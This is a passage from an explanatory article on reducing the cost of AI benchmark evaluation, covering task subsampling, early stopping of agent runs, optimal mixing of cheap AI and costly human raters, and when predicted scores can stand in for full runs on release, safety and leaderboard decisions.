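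Other ways to save money need no past results. Asgari and colleagues got their best score estimates by grouping tasks by traits such as software project and description length, then taking some from each group. Running GPT-5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimate was within 0.8 points of the full score. The method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO, a set of programming contests, it was off by 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for randomly chosen tasks. It picks the same tasks for every agent, so one lucky or unlucky selection affects all the results for a benchmark.

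Choosing fewer tasks also leaves the cost of each remaining task unchanged. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses past records to stop a run once its outcome looks clear, for example when an agent keeps retrying the same edit and gets the same error. It trains its predictors on other agents' runs and tests them on an agent left out of training. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut steps by 26% and tokens by about 30%, and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. A full pass cost between $715 and $935 for three leading models in June 2026, so the saving would be more than $200 if cost falls in proportion to tokens. On the other two benchmarks, the method saved 13 to 25% of the steps.

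### Splitting a budget

So far the developer has chosen between two ways of estimating a score, but she can also mix cheap and costly measurements. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best mix when a cheap rater, such as a small AI model, scores every answer and a costly one, such as a person, scores some of them. The estimate uses the same bias correction as AIPW. The best share of answers to send to the costly rater is

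√( (cheap price / costly price) × *E* / (*V* − *E*) )

Here *V* is the variance of the costly ratings and *E* is the average squared gap between the two raters. Suppose people approve 60% of a model's answers, so *V* is 0.24, and an AI grader disagrees with them on 10%, so *E* is 0.10. If a human rating costs $1 and an AI rating costs 1 cent, people should rate about 8.5% of the answers. The combined estimate is then as precise as one from human ratings alone and costs 52% as much. If an AI rating costs 10 cents, the combined estimate costs 79% as much as human ratings alone. At 25 cents, it costs 6% more.

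In a test comparing GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues sent the expensive rater more of the answers that the cheap rater was unsure about. This gave the same error for about 40% of the usual budget. They had estimated the settings from comparisons between other models, and the gain was smaller when they had to spend the first 200 ratings on learning the settings.

The developer can treat predictions from source models as the cheap rater and her own model's runs as the costly one. If she splits the cost of 40 source models among all her targets, the prediction for one item costs 40 item-runs divided by the number of targets. It follows from the formula that predictions are worth buying only if their cost per item, as a share of the cost of running the target, is below

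( (1 − √(1 − *ρ*²)) / *ρ* )²

where *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and real results. With a correlation of 0.6 the limit is one ninth, which means at least 360 targets. With 0.3 it is about one part in 42, or 1,700 targets. These figures are of the same order as the 500 and 2,500 above, although they come from a different argument. They are a little generous, because the theory assumes an endless supply of new items, and a benchmark has only so many.

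### Which decisions can use a predicted score?

A predicted score is good enough when a mistake is easy to correct. The best example is comparing saved versions of a model during training. The developer does this hundreds of times, so she may reach the break-even point, and each version resembles the ones before it. She mostly needs to know which version is better, and if she picks the wrong one, she will probably find out at the next full test. She should still run both versions on the same items and remember that regression understates gains.

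Predictions are also useful for choosing which benchmarks to run. If BenchPress predicts that the model will score 60% on one benchmark, with a narrow interval, and somewhere between 30% and 70% on another, running the second is a better use of money. Buyers can also limit testing to what they need to make a decision. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) considers a customer who pays for every test of a software agent and wants a good agent within a spending limit. The customer needs only enough evidence to choose an affordable agent that no other affordable agent clearly beats, not the order of the whole leaderboard.

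Release decisions are different, because a mistake may reach millions of users, while skipping even the most expensive runs in the previous part would save only a few thousand dollars. The developer also needs to see how the model fails, and for that she should choose different items than she would to estimate its score. In tests by Asgari and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, the median agent failed 53% of the tasks that an AI judge had rated as hardest, compared with 27% of random tasks. A score based on those hard tasks would be about 26 points too low.

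Running the benchmark matters even more for safety decisions. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test, and a new model's predicted score is 40%. BenchPress's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so the true score could be above the limit. The prediction is also likely to be too low, because a regression fitted to weaker models would underestimate a new hacking ability, and probes of other skills might miss it altogether.

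A claim to the highest score on a benchmark also needs a full run. A record-breaking model scores outside the range of earlier models, where predictions are least accurate, and its margin over the previous best is often only a point or two. Perlitz and colleagues found that even the full HELM benchmark couldn't reliably settle first place. With an equally reasonable choice of scenarios, the top two models would have swapped places about 22% of the time.

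Any predicted score the developer publishes should be labeled as a prediction and include an interval. Otherwise, someone could add it to the next score matrix as a measured result.
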